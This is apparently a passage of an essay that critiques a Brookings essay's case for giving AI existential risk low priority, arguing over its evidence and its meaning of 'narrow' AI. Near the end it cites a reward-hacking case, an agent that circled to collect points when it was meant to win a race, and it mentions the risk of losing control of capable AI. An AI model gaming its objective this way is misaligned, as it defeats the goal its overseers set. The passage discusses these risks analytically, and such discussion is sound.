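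Later events have weakened the essay's evidence. In July 2025, it reported that AI progress had slowed, and found no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. Since then, agents have solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and OpenAI has announced an automated research intern. The essay also cites a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence, but they could still have expected new methods to succeed.

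The reasoning would be doubtful even if the evidence were current, because the essay uses "narrow" in two senses. Its examples of narrow systems include GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which were less capable than people in important ways but could write programs, discuss law and answer questions about biology. These models were narrow only in the sense of being less capable overall than a person, which is no reason to expect any harm they cause to stay in one area. Even a system confined to one area could do enormous harm, for example by designing and producing a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic.

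A definition based on work would change the conclusion more. Brookings cites thinkers who believe that general intelligence requires experience of the physical world, or even sentience. Even if they are right, AI could still learn to do most office work for less than people cost, since no argument here about what AI can do depends on consciousness. General intelligence might then be decades away, while AI that could cause mass unemployment, help a dictator keep power or run as millions of copies might be only a few years away.

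Some of Brookings' advice still applies under the narrower definition, including its support for continued research on misaligned AI today. Its example is an agent that was supposed to win a computer race but learned to collect points by going round in circles. Understanding mistakes like this should be useful whether the next system is a virtual professional or a superintelligence. But to justify giving existential risk a low priority under the narrower definition, Brookings would need evidence that AI able to do most work is also far off, or that people could keep control of it once it arrived.
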